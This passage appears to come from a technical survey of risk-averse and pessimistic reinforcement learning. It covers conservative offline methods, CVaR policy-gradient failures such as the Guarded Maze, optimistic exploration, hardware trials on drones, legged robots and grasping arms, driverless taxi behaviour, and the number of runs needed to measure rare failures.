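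*Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021) addresses this by applying the penalty to the whole predicted distribution of returns. The learner can then calculate a mean or CVaR from the lowered quantiles. The penalty accounts for uncertainty due to limited data, while the choice of which quantiles to average determines how much the learner guards against bad outcomes that occur by chance.

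Van Remmerden and colleagues compared this penalty with the ordinary one on scheduling problems. Their learner predicts quantiles but optimizes the average. They trained each version on randomly generated schedules, then measured how much longer the learner's schedules took than the best known ones, on new problems like those in training and on standard benchmark problems. The last column averages these results and two others in which the learner built 100 schedules and kept the best.

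| Penalty | Weight | Excess time, familiar problems | Excess time, benchmarks | Average change from the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.49% | 10.59% | +1.9% |
| On the mean (default) | 0.05 | 11.19% | 10.45% | – |
| On the mean | 0.1 | 11.36% | 10.81% | +3.2% |
| On the whole distribution | 0.05 | 11.35% | 10.52% | +1.6% |
| On the whole distribution | 1 | 11.59% | 10.81% | +2.8% |
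| On the whole distribution | 5 | 13.40% | 15.59% | +23.6% |

Doubling the ordinary penalty did slightly more harm than removing it, but most of these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. Only the strongest penalty on the whole distribution was clearly worse, and it also made results on the benchmark problems much less consistent between runs. A very weak version, with a weight of 0.025, increased the average excess by 5.3%, more than any other weight except 5, which also suggests that noise explains many of the small differences.

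The row with no penalty still includes some pessimism, because the learner has two value networks and builds its training targets from whichever gives the lower average. If their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the lower of the two estimates is on average 0.56σ below the truth. This resembles a lower confidence bound with κ = 0.56, and it may be why the extra penalty made so little difference.

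The comparison doesn't test whether distributional pessimism protects against bad outcomes. The scheduling problems are deterministic, so the return varies only because the policy's later choices vary, and the learner's objective gives no extra weight to the worst results. The learner's predictions ranked actions almost identically by mean and by 95th percentile (correlation 0.997), so penalising the upper quantiles separately could add little. Van Remmerden and colleagues accept that a learner with a risk-averse objective might benefit.

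### One measure for chance and ignorance

The 1R2R method, from *One Risk to Rule Them All*, uses risk aversion to steer a learner away from both gambles and unfamiliar situations. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes train several models of the world on the same records. Where records are plentiful, the models make similar predictions, and any remaining spread reflects chance. Where records are scarce, the predictions also differ from model to model. 1R2R pools the predicted outcomes and gives the bad ones more weight, which discourages both kinds of risk without a separate penalty for each.

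Route A, as before, returns 10 when it succeeds and −20 when it fails. If four models' estimates of the chance of failure are 0, 0, 10% and 30%, the pooled chance is 10%, so CVaR at 0.2 is −5, the same as if all four estimates were 10%. A robust learner that plans for the average return under the worst of the four models would value the route at 1. The pooled measure is more cautious here because it guards against bad luck as well as a bad model.

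Treating the two alike is convenient, but the designer can no longer choose how cautious to be about each. An owner who will gamble on known odds and wants protection only from gaps in the records would find 1R2R too cautious on Route A. The method also applies its risk measure at every step, so its caution can compound over a long task.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes tested 1R2R on standard deterministic tasks and on tasks with random outcomes, including simulated currency exchange and HIV treatment. They report strong results on the deterministic tasks and better results than existing methods on risk-sensitive measures in the random ones. The deterministic tasks are a useful check because their outcomes involve no randomness, so any benefit from caution must come from avoiding situations where the models' predictions are uncertain.

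### What the records contain

A pessimistic learner rates unfamiliar actions lower, whether they are good or bad. Records that include many bad decisions can therefore be more useful than records of good ones, because they show the learner which actions are bad. Van Remmerden and colleagues tested this by training their learner on four sets of schedules: one from simple dispatching rules, one from a genetic algorithm, which improves schedules by repeated variation and selection, one combining these two sets, and one of random schedules.

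| Source of the records | Variety of recorded decisions | Excess time, source's best schedules | Excess time, learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 1.0 | 14.1% | 12.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 3.0 | 6.7% | 13.1% |
| Both | 4.0 | 6.7% | 11.3% |
| Random choices | 7.7 | 28.2% | 10.7% |

Variety here means the number of distinct state-action pairs, relative to the number in the dispatching-rule data. The learner did best when it trained on the random schedules, even though the best of these were far worse than the best from the other sources. The genetic algorithm produced better schedules than the dispatching rules did, but its schedules resembled one another, so the learner had little evidence about the alternatives.

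Across these four sets and four others, policies learned from more varied sets had less excess time (rank correlation −0.95). The average quality of the recorded schedules was not significantly related to excess time. In one of the additional sets, 10% of the dispatching rules' choices were random. The learned policy's excess fell from 12.3% to 11.0% with this set, but the set also contained about six times as many schedules.

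Implicit Q-learning did not do better with random records. Its excess was 21.3% with them and 19.2% with the combined set. This fits the explanation, since the method never evaluates unrecorded actions and so benefits less from evidence that they are bad.

Van Remmerden and colleagues varied the penalty only on the random set, which already contained most of the relevant actions, and they suggest that such records need only mild conservatism. They did not repeat the sweep on the narrower sets, where the best penalty could be larger.

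Random records work in scheduling because every schedule runs to completion and each step's reward shows exactly how much that decision delayed the finish. Many robot tasks lack these features. When van Remmerden and colleagues gave each recorded schedule a 10% chance of ending at every step, the learned policy's excess rose from 11.6% to 39.1% with random records and from 11.9% to 27.4% with records from dispatching rules. A walking robot that moves at random soon falls, so its records would also end early. They would contain plenty of evidence about bad first steps but almost none about what to do later, and a pessimistic learner would have to assign low values to everything beyond the fall.

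## Studies of training: how risk-averse learners get stuck

Cautious learners often settle on a bad policy even when their objective favours a good one, because they either throw away the experience that would teach them the good policy or never collect it. This happens even to learners that can keep acting in their environment, which should be able to correct needless caution by trying the actions they have avoided.

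### Learning only from the worst episodes

Policy gradient methods adjust a policy directly. After a batch of episodes, the learner makes the actions from good episodes more likely and those from bad ones less likely. In 2015 Aviv Tamar and colleagues adapted this to CVaR. Their learner runs N episodes, keeps the fraction α with the lowest returns, and computes

update = (1/(αN)) × Σ (Rᵢ − q) × gᵢ.

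The sum runs over the kept episodes. Rᵢ is the return of episode i, q is the α-quantile of the batch's returns, and gᵢ is the change to the policy that would make that episode's actions more likely. Since Rᵢ is never above q for these episodes, the update makes their actions less likely, in proportion to how far each return fell below q.

Suppose the delivery robot makes 20 trips per update and α is 0.2. If the four worst trips return −40, −35, −33 and −32, q is −32 and their weights are −8, −3, −1 and 0. The other 16 trips have no effect, whether they return −31 or 100.

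Learning from only the worst fraction α of episodes is slow and noisy. With α at 0.05, a learner that runs 400 episodes uses only the worst 20. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) proves that drawing every episode from the worst 5% instead would cut the variance of the updates to a twentieth or less.

The update can also vanish. If the robot's four worst trips all return −32, every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change, even if some other trips were excellent. This is most likely when rewards take only a few distinct values, as in many tasks where an episode either succeeds or fails.

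### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues built a small maze in which both problems matter. A robot earns 16 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, up to 32. The short route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes. The guard imposes a penalty drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32, so it is usually moderate but occasionally very large. The long route avoids the zone.

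| Behaviour | Mean return | Average over the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 9.6 minus steps | −60.4 minus steps |
| Long route | 16 minus steps | 16 minus steps |
| Reach neither the goal nor the guard | −32 | −32 |

The payment to the guard averages 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 per trip, which is less than the penalty for the long route's extra steps, so a risk-neutral robot takes the short route. In the worst 5% of trips, however, the payment averages about 76. A robot that maximises CVaR at 0.05 should therefore take the long route, which returns at least −16.

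The standard CVaR learner never learned to do so. At the start of training, about 70% of its episodes reached the goal by the short route and 10% by the long one. It learned to avoid the guard, and by about the 15th update the long route's share had risen to as much as 50%. But those successful episodes were never among the worst 5%, so they did not affect the policy. After about ten updates, the worst episodes in most batches were those where the robot reached neither the goal nor the guard. They all returned −32, so the update was zero. After that, only the optimiser's leftover momentum from earlier updates changed the policy, and by the 30th update the robot reached neither in as many as 90% of episodes.

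Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success, and they show that a learner is very unlikely to escape it by luck. Suppose that a fraction β of episodes share the lowest return, and that β is larger than α. The probability that the learner gets any useful signal in n updates is then at most

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²).

In their example, α is 0.05, β is 0.25 and each update uses 400 episodes. About 100 of these would share the lowest return, and the learner gets a signal only if fewer than 20 do. The probability of this happening even once in a million updates is below one in ten million. Larger batches make it even less likely, because the share of episodes with the lowest return stays closer to 25%. Starting from a trained risk-neutral policy doesn't help, since that policy already prefers the short route.

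### Tightening gradually and practising hard cases

An episode can go badly because of the robot's actions or because of bad luck. A cautious learner should prepare for bad luck, but it also needs to see which actions succeed. Greenberg and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2022 that separates these two causes.

The learner starts risk-neutral, and α then falls at a constant rate to its final level over the first 80% of training. In the maze, which took 250 updates, α was about 0.53 after 100 updates and reached 0.05 after 200. Meanwhile, a separate program makes the training conditions harder. It measures how often, in the worst episodes, the guard appeared and how large a penalty it imposed. It then moves the settings for four-fifths of new episodes towards those values and keeps the original settings for the rest.

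The robot learned to take the long route only when training combined harder conditions with a gradual increase in risk aversion. With harder conditions alone, it got stuck as before. When training only increased its risk aversion gradually, the robot learned the short route while it was still nearly risk-neutral. By the time it was cautious enough to give up that route, it had stopped trying the long one.

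It is less clear why the harder conditions preserve caution in the early phase. The method reweights episodes from those conditions to correct for their changed frequency, and an exact correction would leave a risk-neutral learner risk-neutral. But Greenberg and colleagues limited the weights to between 1/5 and 5, so very large payments could still count for more than their true frequency warrants, which may explain part of the benefit.

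They also tested a simulated car that follows an erratic driver for 30 seconds. The leading car brakes hard in about 4% of episodes, and the objective was to minimize the average cost in the worst 1% of episodes. The full method reduced that cost by 28% compared with the other learners and avoided the rare collisions that the risk-neutral learner had. The standard CVaR learner followed too far behind, and its average cost in the worst 1% of episodes was higher than the risk-neutral learner's.

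In the third task, a controller decides how many servers to pay for while users send requests. Demand peaks suddenly in about one of every 72 episodes, each an hour long. The table shows costs relative to those of the risk-neutral learner, which are set to 100.

| Learner | Usual number of servers | Average cost | Average cost in the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| Standard CVaR gradient | 8 | 160 | 67 |
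| Gradual tightening and hard conditions | 5 | 107 | 56 |

The standard learner protected against high costs in the worst episodes here by running eight servers all the time. The full method added servers when a peak arrived, which cost less both on average and in the worst episodes. Most of the standard learner's 60% increase in average cost was therefore unnecessary for protection. A designer who saw only the first two rows would have greatly overestimated how much protection raises average cost.

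### Learning from the other episodes

The 2022 method requires some control over training conditions. A designer can make a simulated guard appear more often, but may not be able to do the same with real traffic. Later researchers therefore looked for ways to use the discarded episodes.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, start from the observation that a careful driver behaves like any other driver on an empty road. Their policy mixes two others,

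π(a|s) = w(s) × π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s)) × πⁿ(a|s),

where πⁿ is risk-neutral, π′ is adjustable, and the weight w(s) can differ from state to state. The CVaR gradient trains π′ and w. In most of the tests, πⁿ learned from all the stored episodes through implicit Q-learning, the offline method that estimates values from recorded actions. Since πⁿ often succeeds, the worst episodes are less likely to share a single return, and the CVaR gradient has something to work with.

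In a smaller maze, w was high only near the start, where the robot chooses its route. The mixture learned the safe route, while the standard CVaR gradient failed. However, the mixture had an advantage because the researchers gave it the best risk-neutral policy in advance. They also simulated two running robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which earned reward for moving away from the start in either direction but received very noisy rewards on one side. Robots trained with the standard learner, which used only three episodes per update, stayed near the start, while those trained with the mixture ran away from the noisy side.

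This approach suits tasks in which cautious and risk-neutral behaviour differ in only a few states. If caution requires a different action in almost every state, the risk-neutral part helps little.

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the fact that CVaR at level α is the average of the quantiles from 0 to α. Raising those quantiles raises CVaR, and a learner can use all its episodes to estimate how to raise them. A network predicts ten quantiles of the return from each state. In the simplest version, the learner scores actions with the same unequal weights it uses to update those predictions. For the 0.1 quantile, a result above the prediction scores 0.1 and one below it scores −0.9, so good episodes still change the policy, though each changes it less than a bad one. The learner adds this signal to the ordinary CVaR gradient.

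The comparison covered three tasks, with ten training runs each and 20 episodes per update. The standard CVaR gradient uses two of the 20 episodes in each update in the maze and four in the other tasks. Return capping, another recent method, treats every return above a target as equal to the target.

| Method | Maze, α = 0.1 | Lunar lander, α = 0.2 | Balancing a pole, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR gradient | failed | learned slowly | safe, but learned slowly |
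| Mixture policy | not tested | slightly better than standard | faster than standard, slower than the rest |
| Return capping | high return, but not always by the safe route | high return, but less often on the safe side | high return, but often in the noisy region |
| Quantile gradient | safe route, learned quickly | almost always landed on the safe side | high return and safe |

The differences between safe and unsafe behaviour are large. Landing on the unsafe side adds random noise with a standard deviation of 100, which lowers the average of the worst fifth of landings by about 140 points, more than the 100 points a successful landing earns. In the balancing task, a controller that stays in the noisy region for all 300 steps averages 300 across all episodes, but only about 58 in the worst fifth.

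These experiments show which methods can find a safe policy, but they don't measure how much safety reduces the mean return. In the lander and balancing tasks, the noise averages zero, so avoiding it doesn't necessarily lower the mean return. Luo and Delage also left out the 2022 method because it needs control over the environment. They haven't proved that their own updates converge. They dropped HalfCheetah and Ant after finding that a policy could earn high returns while wandering near the start, which makes safe behaviour hard to identify.

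### Pessimistic estimates during learning

Many learners without any risk-averse objective are cautious too, because they use pessimistic value estimates. An actor-critic method trains a policy, the actor, to choose actions that a value network, the critic, rates highly. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found that the critic tends to overestimate, for the same reason as an offline learner: the actor seeks out actions whose errors happen to be positive. Their remedy, clipped double Q-learning, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate:

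target = reward + γ × min(Q₁, Q₂).

The pessimistic method greatly reduced overestimation on two simulated walking tasks. The complete algorithm, which also included other changes, outperformed the best existing methods on all seven tasks tested. Some pessimism can therefore raise average performance when estimates would otherwise be too high.

But taking the lower of two estimates can overcorrect. If their errors are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the lower estimate is on average about 0.56σ too low, as with the two value networks in the scheduling study.

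The bias can accumulate, because each estimate builds on the next. If every step adds a bias b, the total is

b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ),

which is 100 times b when γ is 0.99. A bias of −0.56 per step would then lower the estimate by 56. The true figure is usually smaller. Two critics that learn from the same data make similar errors, and if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the bias falls to about 0.18σ. The actor's preference for overestimated actions also pushes the other way.

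Using the lower of the two critics' estimates can change the robot's choices because it reduces values most where the estimates differ most, which tends to be on unfamiliar actions. Suppose the critics estimate the value of a familiar route at 7.8 and 8.2 and of a new route at 6 and 12, and the true values are 8 and 9. The lower estimates are 7.8 and 6, so the robot keeps taking the familiar route and never gathers the data that would bring the two estimates for the new route closer together.

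Fujimoto and colleagues considered underestimating an action's value far preferable to overestimating it, because the policy avoids underestimated actions and so the errors don't spread. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly argues that underestimation may slow improvement, while overestimation drives the actor towards actions that only seem valuable. Both arguments are sound, but a learner that avoids an action can't discover that its estimate was too low, whereas an overestimate leads it to try the action and see the result.

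### Exploring optimistically

One solution is to be optimistic about which actions to try and pessimistic about what to learn from them. Optimistic actor-critic, which Kamil Ciosek and colleagues proposed in 2019, scores actions for exploration by

average of the two estimates + β × half the gap between them.

Setting β to −1 gives the lower estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the higher one. With β at 1, the new route scores 12 and the familiar one 8.2, so the robot tries the new route. If experience then moves the new route's two estimates to 8.8 and 9.2, even the lower one is above 8.2, and the robot would choose the new route even with the pessimistic setting of −1. Tactical optimism and pessimism, a method by Ted Moskovitz and colleagues, instead switches between optimism and pessimism when it updates the policy.

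*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* introduces ORAC, a method for learners that must keep the tail of a safety cost within a limit. ORAC explores using a high estimate of reward and a low estimate of tail cost. It raises the weight on cost when the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it when the estimate is below the limit.

The researchers tested ORAC on a version of the Guarded Maze in which the guard adds to a separate safety cost. When the guard appeared rarely enough, WCSAC, the existing method that penalises an estimate of the worst costs, took neither route. The researchers attribute this to WCSAC overestimating the long route's cost, which made the robot less likely to explore it. ORAC found the long route, and they also report that it balanced reward and cost better on two navigation tasks and in a simulation of building energy use.

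More exploration would probably not have helped the CVaR gradient in the original maze, because up to half the episodes already took the long route and the learner discarded them. When a cautious controller makes no progress, its designer can check whether any episodes succeed. If none do, the learner needs to explore more; otherwise, it needs to use the successful ones.

Optimistic exploration doesn't solve every problem of this kind either. Tetteh and Fleming's controller also explored optimistically, but on navigation tasks stronger penalties still eliminated the return without making the worst outcomes safe. Optimistic exploration can also cause more accidents during training, because the robot tries actions without knowing how much harm they will do. Such accidents may be acceptable in a simulation, but are much less so on a machine that can break.

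### The best level of pessimism varies

Other recent methods make the pessimism milder or adjustable. *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) combines the lower and higher of the two estimates. An equal mixture is their average, which has no bias if each estimate is right on average. The paper proves that its estimates converge to the correct values for a wide range of mixtures, but the proof doesn't cover how well the robot explores before then.

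Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a random multiple of the uncertainty from each value estimate. Sometimes the multiple is close to zero, so an uncertain action keeps nearly its full estimated value. They aim to limit overestimation without suppressing exploration, and report results that match or beat existing methods on eight control tasks.

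*Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) tested five levels of pessimism, using a critic that measures the randomness of outcomes, and found that their effect differed between environments. In harder ones, much of the uncertainty may come from the environment itself, and the researchers suggest that strong pessimism then slows learning by discouraging exploration. More data would not remove a penalty for this kind of uncertainty.

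The best level of pessimism can also change when a controller moves to a new task. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies learners that train on recorded data and then continue to learn by acting. The researchers prepared four policies, ranging from the most optimistic, which maximised predicted reward, to the most pessimistic, which minimised uncertainty. The most pessimistic policy earned the highest return when the later task matched the recorded one, but the most optimistic did best when the researchers changed the rewards and the way the environment responded. They found the same reversal in four controlled settings.

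A policy that stays with what the records support does well on a familiar task, but when the task changes, some of those records become misleading and the learner has more to gain from exploring. The researchers therefore keep a pool of policies and let a second learner choose among them at every step, based on the current state and the rewards each policy has earned. This method had the best average return on both familiar and changed tasks, though someone who cares most about avoiding bad episodes might still prefer a more pessimistic policy.

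## Tests on physical robots and vehicles

Most of the controllers described so far ran only in simulation. A few research groups have tested risk-averse controllers on real machines at different risk settings. More cautious settings usually reduced collisions or falls but slowed the robot, and the strictest settings sometimes stopped it from doing its task. Most trials had 15 or fewer runs per setting on each course, which is enough to show large differences in common failures but too few to measure rare ones.

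### A drone among obstacles

In *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2022) flew a 27.5-gram drone through three cluttered courses. The drone detects obstacles with four laser beams and misses anything between them. Its network learned the distribution of returns in simulation, with a random CVaR level in each episode, so the drone can fly at any level without retraining.

The researchers compared a version with a strict level of 0.1, a version with the risk-neutral level of 1, and an adaptive version that becomes more cautious when the lower half of its predicted returns spreads out. Each version made nine flights on the first course and three on each of the others.

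| Setting | Successful flights | Time, course 1 | Time, course 2 | Time, course 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 0.1 | 15 of 15 | 14.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.5 s |
| Adaptive | 15 of 15 | 12.3 s | 13.4 s | 18.0 s |
| Risk-neutral | 10 of 15 | 10.1 s | 12.5 s | no success |

All five failures were collisions. If the strict and risk-neutral settings were equally safe, the chance of all five happening to the risk-neutral drone would be about 2%. The strict setting made successful flights take 33% to 42% longer on the first two courses, and the adaptive version recovered roughly half or more of the added time.

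The real drone showed the same trade-off as the simulation, but not to the same degree. With 12 simulated obstacles, the strict setting reduced collisions from 41% of episodes to 17% but more than doubled the flight time. The simulated drone also ran out of time in about a quarter of episodes under this setting, so its success rate was almost the same as under the risk-neutral setting. The real drone never ran out of time, but at every setting it got stuck in the corner of a U-shaped obstacle. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of similar obstacles in training.

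### Legged robots that refuse or stall

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, tested three policies on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Two maximise the mean return while keeping CVaR above a floor, with CVaR levels of 0.05 and 0.25, and the third is risk-neutral. They ran each policy 15 times each on flat ground, a ramp, and artificial grass with soft cones hidden underneath. All three policies succeeded in every run on flat ground.

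| Policy | Reward per second, flat | Success, ramp | Time, ramp | Success, grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 0.05 | 1.05 | 55% | 19.0 s | 85% |
| CVaR at 0.25 | 1.31 | 70% | 12.5 s | 60% |
| Risk-neutral | 1.35 | 30% | 7.4 s | 55% |

(Most of these percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 15, so they are best read as approximate.)

Under the strictest policy, the robot took short steps and failed to climb the ramp in 30% of runs. When the researchers commanded full speed, it stopped advancing on the ramp, and on the grass when a cone trapped its foot. On the ramp, the strictest policy was slower than the moderate one and succeeded less often (55% of runs versus 70%), although with so few runs the difference in success could easily be chance. On grass, the same caution kept the robot upright most often.

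The risk-neutral policy had the highest return on a simulated 20-degree incline but the lowest success rate on the real ramp. The tests also posed different hazards, since the real ramp had edges to drift off and caused unexpected contacts.

Zeng and Dixit also let a program try all three policies and gradually favour the one with the highest reward. Within about two minutes it settled on the risk-neutral policy on flat ground and the moderate one on the ramp. On grass it ruled out the strictest policy, which earned the least reward per second. The robot fell least often under that policy, so an owner worried about falls would have preferred it.

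ANYmal, a larger legged robot, sometimes refused to attempt a climb when its controller was set to be risk-averse. In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) commanded it to climb two steps at 1.2 metres per second, in 45 trials. It never succeeded on the 41 cm step. It tried and failed all seven times under each of the risk-neutral and risk-seeking settings, but refused six times out of seven under the risk-averse setting, which was the better choice.

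| Setting, 27 cm step | Refused | Tried and failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Risk-neutral | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Risk-seeking | 0 | 3 | 5 |

On the lower step, the risk-averse robot succeeded in two of eight trials, refusing twice and failing four times, while the risk-seeking one succeeded in five of eight and failed three times. (The paper's text and table disagree about which step had eight trials per setting, and these counts follow the table.) If the two settings were equally capable, a gap in successes at least this large in the same direction would still occur about 16% of the time. The refusals match the simulation, where the risk-averse robot would not climb a 55 cm barrier that the risk-seeking one usually got over.

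Hardware demonstrations don't always measure the trade-off. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (Shi, Bai and colleagues, 2023) trains a legged robot on CVaR at 0.5 and shows it recovering from pushes and missed steps. The paper reports success rates only for simulation, so it is unclear how often the real robot fell or how much speed it lost.

### Robot arms that gain from caution

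The largest trial showed no loss of average performance. In *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping*, Bodnar, Li and colleagues (2019) trained policies on about 560,000 recorded grasping episodes and tested each policy with 210 grasps spread over seven robot arms. The simulated policies in the table learned by trial and error instead. The Wang measure gives more weight to bad outcomes without discarding the good ones.

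| Policy | Real grasps that succeeded | Simulated grasps that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, Wang measure | 87.6% | 94.2% |
| Risk-averse, CVaR at 0.4 | 85.2% | 93.8% |
| Risk-averse, power-law weights | 83.8% | 95.0% |
| Risk-neutral | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Risk-seeking, Wang measure | 78.1% | 89.8% |

Caution also improves success here because a careful grip is more likely to hold. The risk-averse arms moved objects to easier positions, and the CVaR policy dropped poorly held objects to try again. The three risk-averse policies together broke one gripper finger, while the risk-seeking policy broke four.

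The best risk-averse policy's gain over the risk-neutral policy is uncertain. The difference between 82.0% and 87.6% is about 1.6 standard errors, and 87.6% is the best of three risk-averse results. The difference between the best risk-averse policy and the risk-seeking one is better supported, at about 2.6 standard errors.

The risk-averse arms could still be too cautious. With paper cup sleeves, which are hard to grasp, they often kept looking for an ideal position and never attempted a grasp. In simulation, a more cautious policy with CVaR at 0.25 tended to stop immediately, which carried no penalty, and its success rate fluctuated during training. Bodnar and colleagues did not try that setting on the real arms.

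### Wheeled robots

There is less evidence from wheeled robots. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Choi, Dance and colleagues, 2021) presents a controller that lets a mobile robot navigate offices at different levels of caution without retraining. Liu and colleagues point out that the level of caution stays fixed during each task, whereas their drone adjusts its caution as it flies.

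*EVORA* (2023) describes off-road vehicles that plan using the CVaR of their predicted traction. The vehicles also avoid terrain where those predictions are unreliable, which guards against gaps in the model's knowledge rather than random variation in traction. The paper reports that avoiding such terrain improved the success rate and reduced how often a person had to intervene.

In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained a wheeled robot with an arm to follow an adjustable risk setting, but only in simulation. Performance fell severely at CVaR levels below 0.05. They suspect the estimates became too noisy, because these levels use fewer than ten of the 200 quantiles the learner predicts.

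### The freezing robot problem

A robot can also stop because its planner allows for too many possible movements by the people nearby. Suppose a person stands in the middle of a corridor 3 metres wide and can walk at 1.4 metres per second in any direction. Within two seconds, the person could be anywhere up to 2.8 metres away, which covers the full width of the corridor. A planner that avoids every position the person could reach finds no path, so the robot stops, even though the person would probably leave room to pass. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes this failure, known as the freezing robot problem, partly to an "uncertainty explosion", in which overly conservative predictions for everyone nearby rule out all of the robot's possible movements.

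Better predictions alone don't solve the problem. If three people are walking side by side towards the robot, an accurate forecast of their present paths may show the whole corridor blocked. People usually make room for someone coming the other way, but a planner that ignores this will still stop or take a long detour.

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause proposed in 2010 that a robot should predict its own path and other people's paths together, so that its plan accounts for people making room. Trautman and colleagues later tested the idea in 488 runs among real crowds. Their best cooperative planner performed about as well as a person steering the robot remotely. A planner that didn't expect people to make room behaved unsafely more than three times as often as that one.

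In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that predicts where it might get stuck or obstruct people and steers around that zone, while a learned controller handles collision avoidance. From tests in simulation and on real robots, they report over 80% less freezing and success rates up to 50% higher than with earlier methods in challenging scenarios.

Counting on people to cooperate is also risky, because someone looking at a phone may not move aside. The robot has to detect that its prediction is failing early enough to stop.

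### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have travelled much further than any research robot, but their record doesn't isolate the effect of a risk setting. Alphabet's Waymo taxis were long known for hesitating. According to electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025), passengers and other road users complained that the cars waited for minutes behind badly parked vehicles and hesitated too long when merging.

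By late 2025 Waymo's cars had become more assertive. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes illegal U-turns, fast starts at green lights and two Waymos changing lanes at the same time in a San Francisco tunnel. *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively* (Wilkins) reports that the company made the change deliberately and wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive".

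These accounts rely mostly on what passengers and other drivers noticed. They don't compare rates of needless braking, blocked lanes or collisions before and after the change, so it is unclear how much delay the old caution caused or whether the new style is more dangerous.

Waymo estimates that at least 841 people avoided injuries over its whole fleet's 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, or about three per million miles. This total combines miles from before and after the change in driving style, so it doesn't measure the effect of that change.

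Caution can also be misplaced. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Still Has A Problem Stopping For School Buses* (March 2026) reported that a Waymo had briefly blocked an ambulance in Austin and that the company's cars were still failing to stop for school buses. Hesitation may explain the blocked ambulance but not the failure to stop for buses, so making the cars more or less cautious overall would not fix both problems.

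A more serious case involved Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that General Motors has since closed. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) describes an October 2023 crash in San Francisco in which another driver struck a pedestrian, who ended up under a Cruise taxi. The taxi then rolled 20 feet to the curb, dragging the pedestrian. Pulling over is normally cautious, but here the car should have stayed still.

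None of these effects can be traced to a learned risk setting, because driverless cars combine learned components with hand-written rules and the reports don't identify which part changed. A car could become more assertive because of a new rule for lane changes, a smaller penalty for driving close to obstacles or a retrained model of other drivers.

### How many runs a rare failure takes

If a robot fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a failure is

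(1 − p)ⁿ.

If runs are independent and a robot fails in 1% of them, its chance of completing 300 in a row without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. After 300 failure-free runs, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. For large n, the upper limit after n failure-free runs is roughly 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still allowed at 95% confidence |
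|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The strict drone's 15 clean flights are thus compatible with a collision on almost one flight in five. Even that estimate is optimistic, because repeated flights along the same course aren't fully independent. If one run fails, the number of runs needed to support the same 1% limit rises from about 300 to 473.

Measuring how bad the worst 1% of runs are takes even more data. Fifteen runs have only a 14% chance of including one from the worst 1%, and an estimate of CVaR at 0.01 from 300 runs averages only the worst three. Researchers would need about 2,300 runs of each controller to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, a difference between one that fails on 1% of runs and one that fails on 2%.

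By the same arithmetic, if an event happens once in 100 million miles, a company would need its fleet to drive about 300 million miles without one to show that its cars do better. A major software change can restart the count, since miles driven with the old version are weak evidence about the new one.
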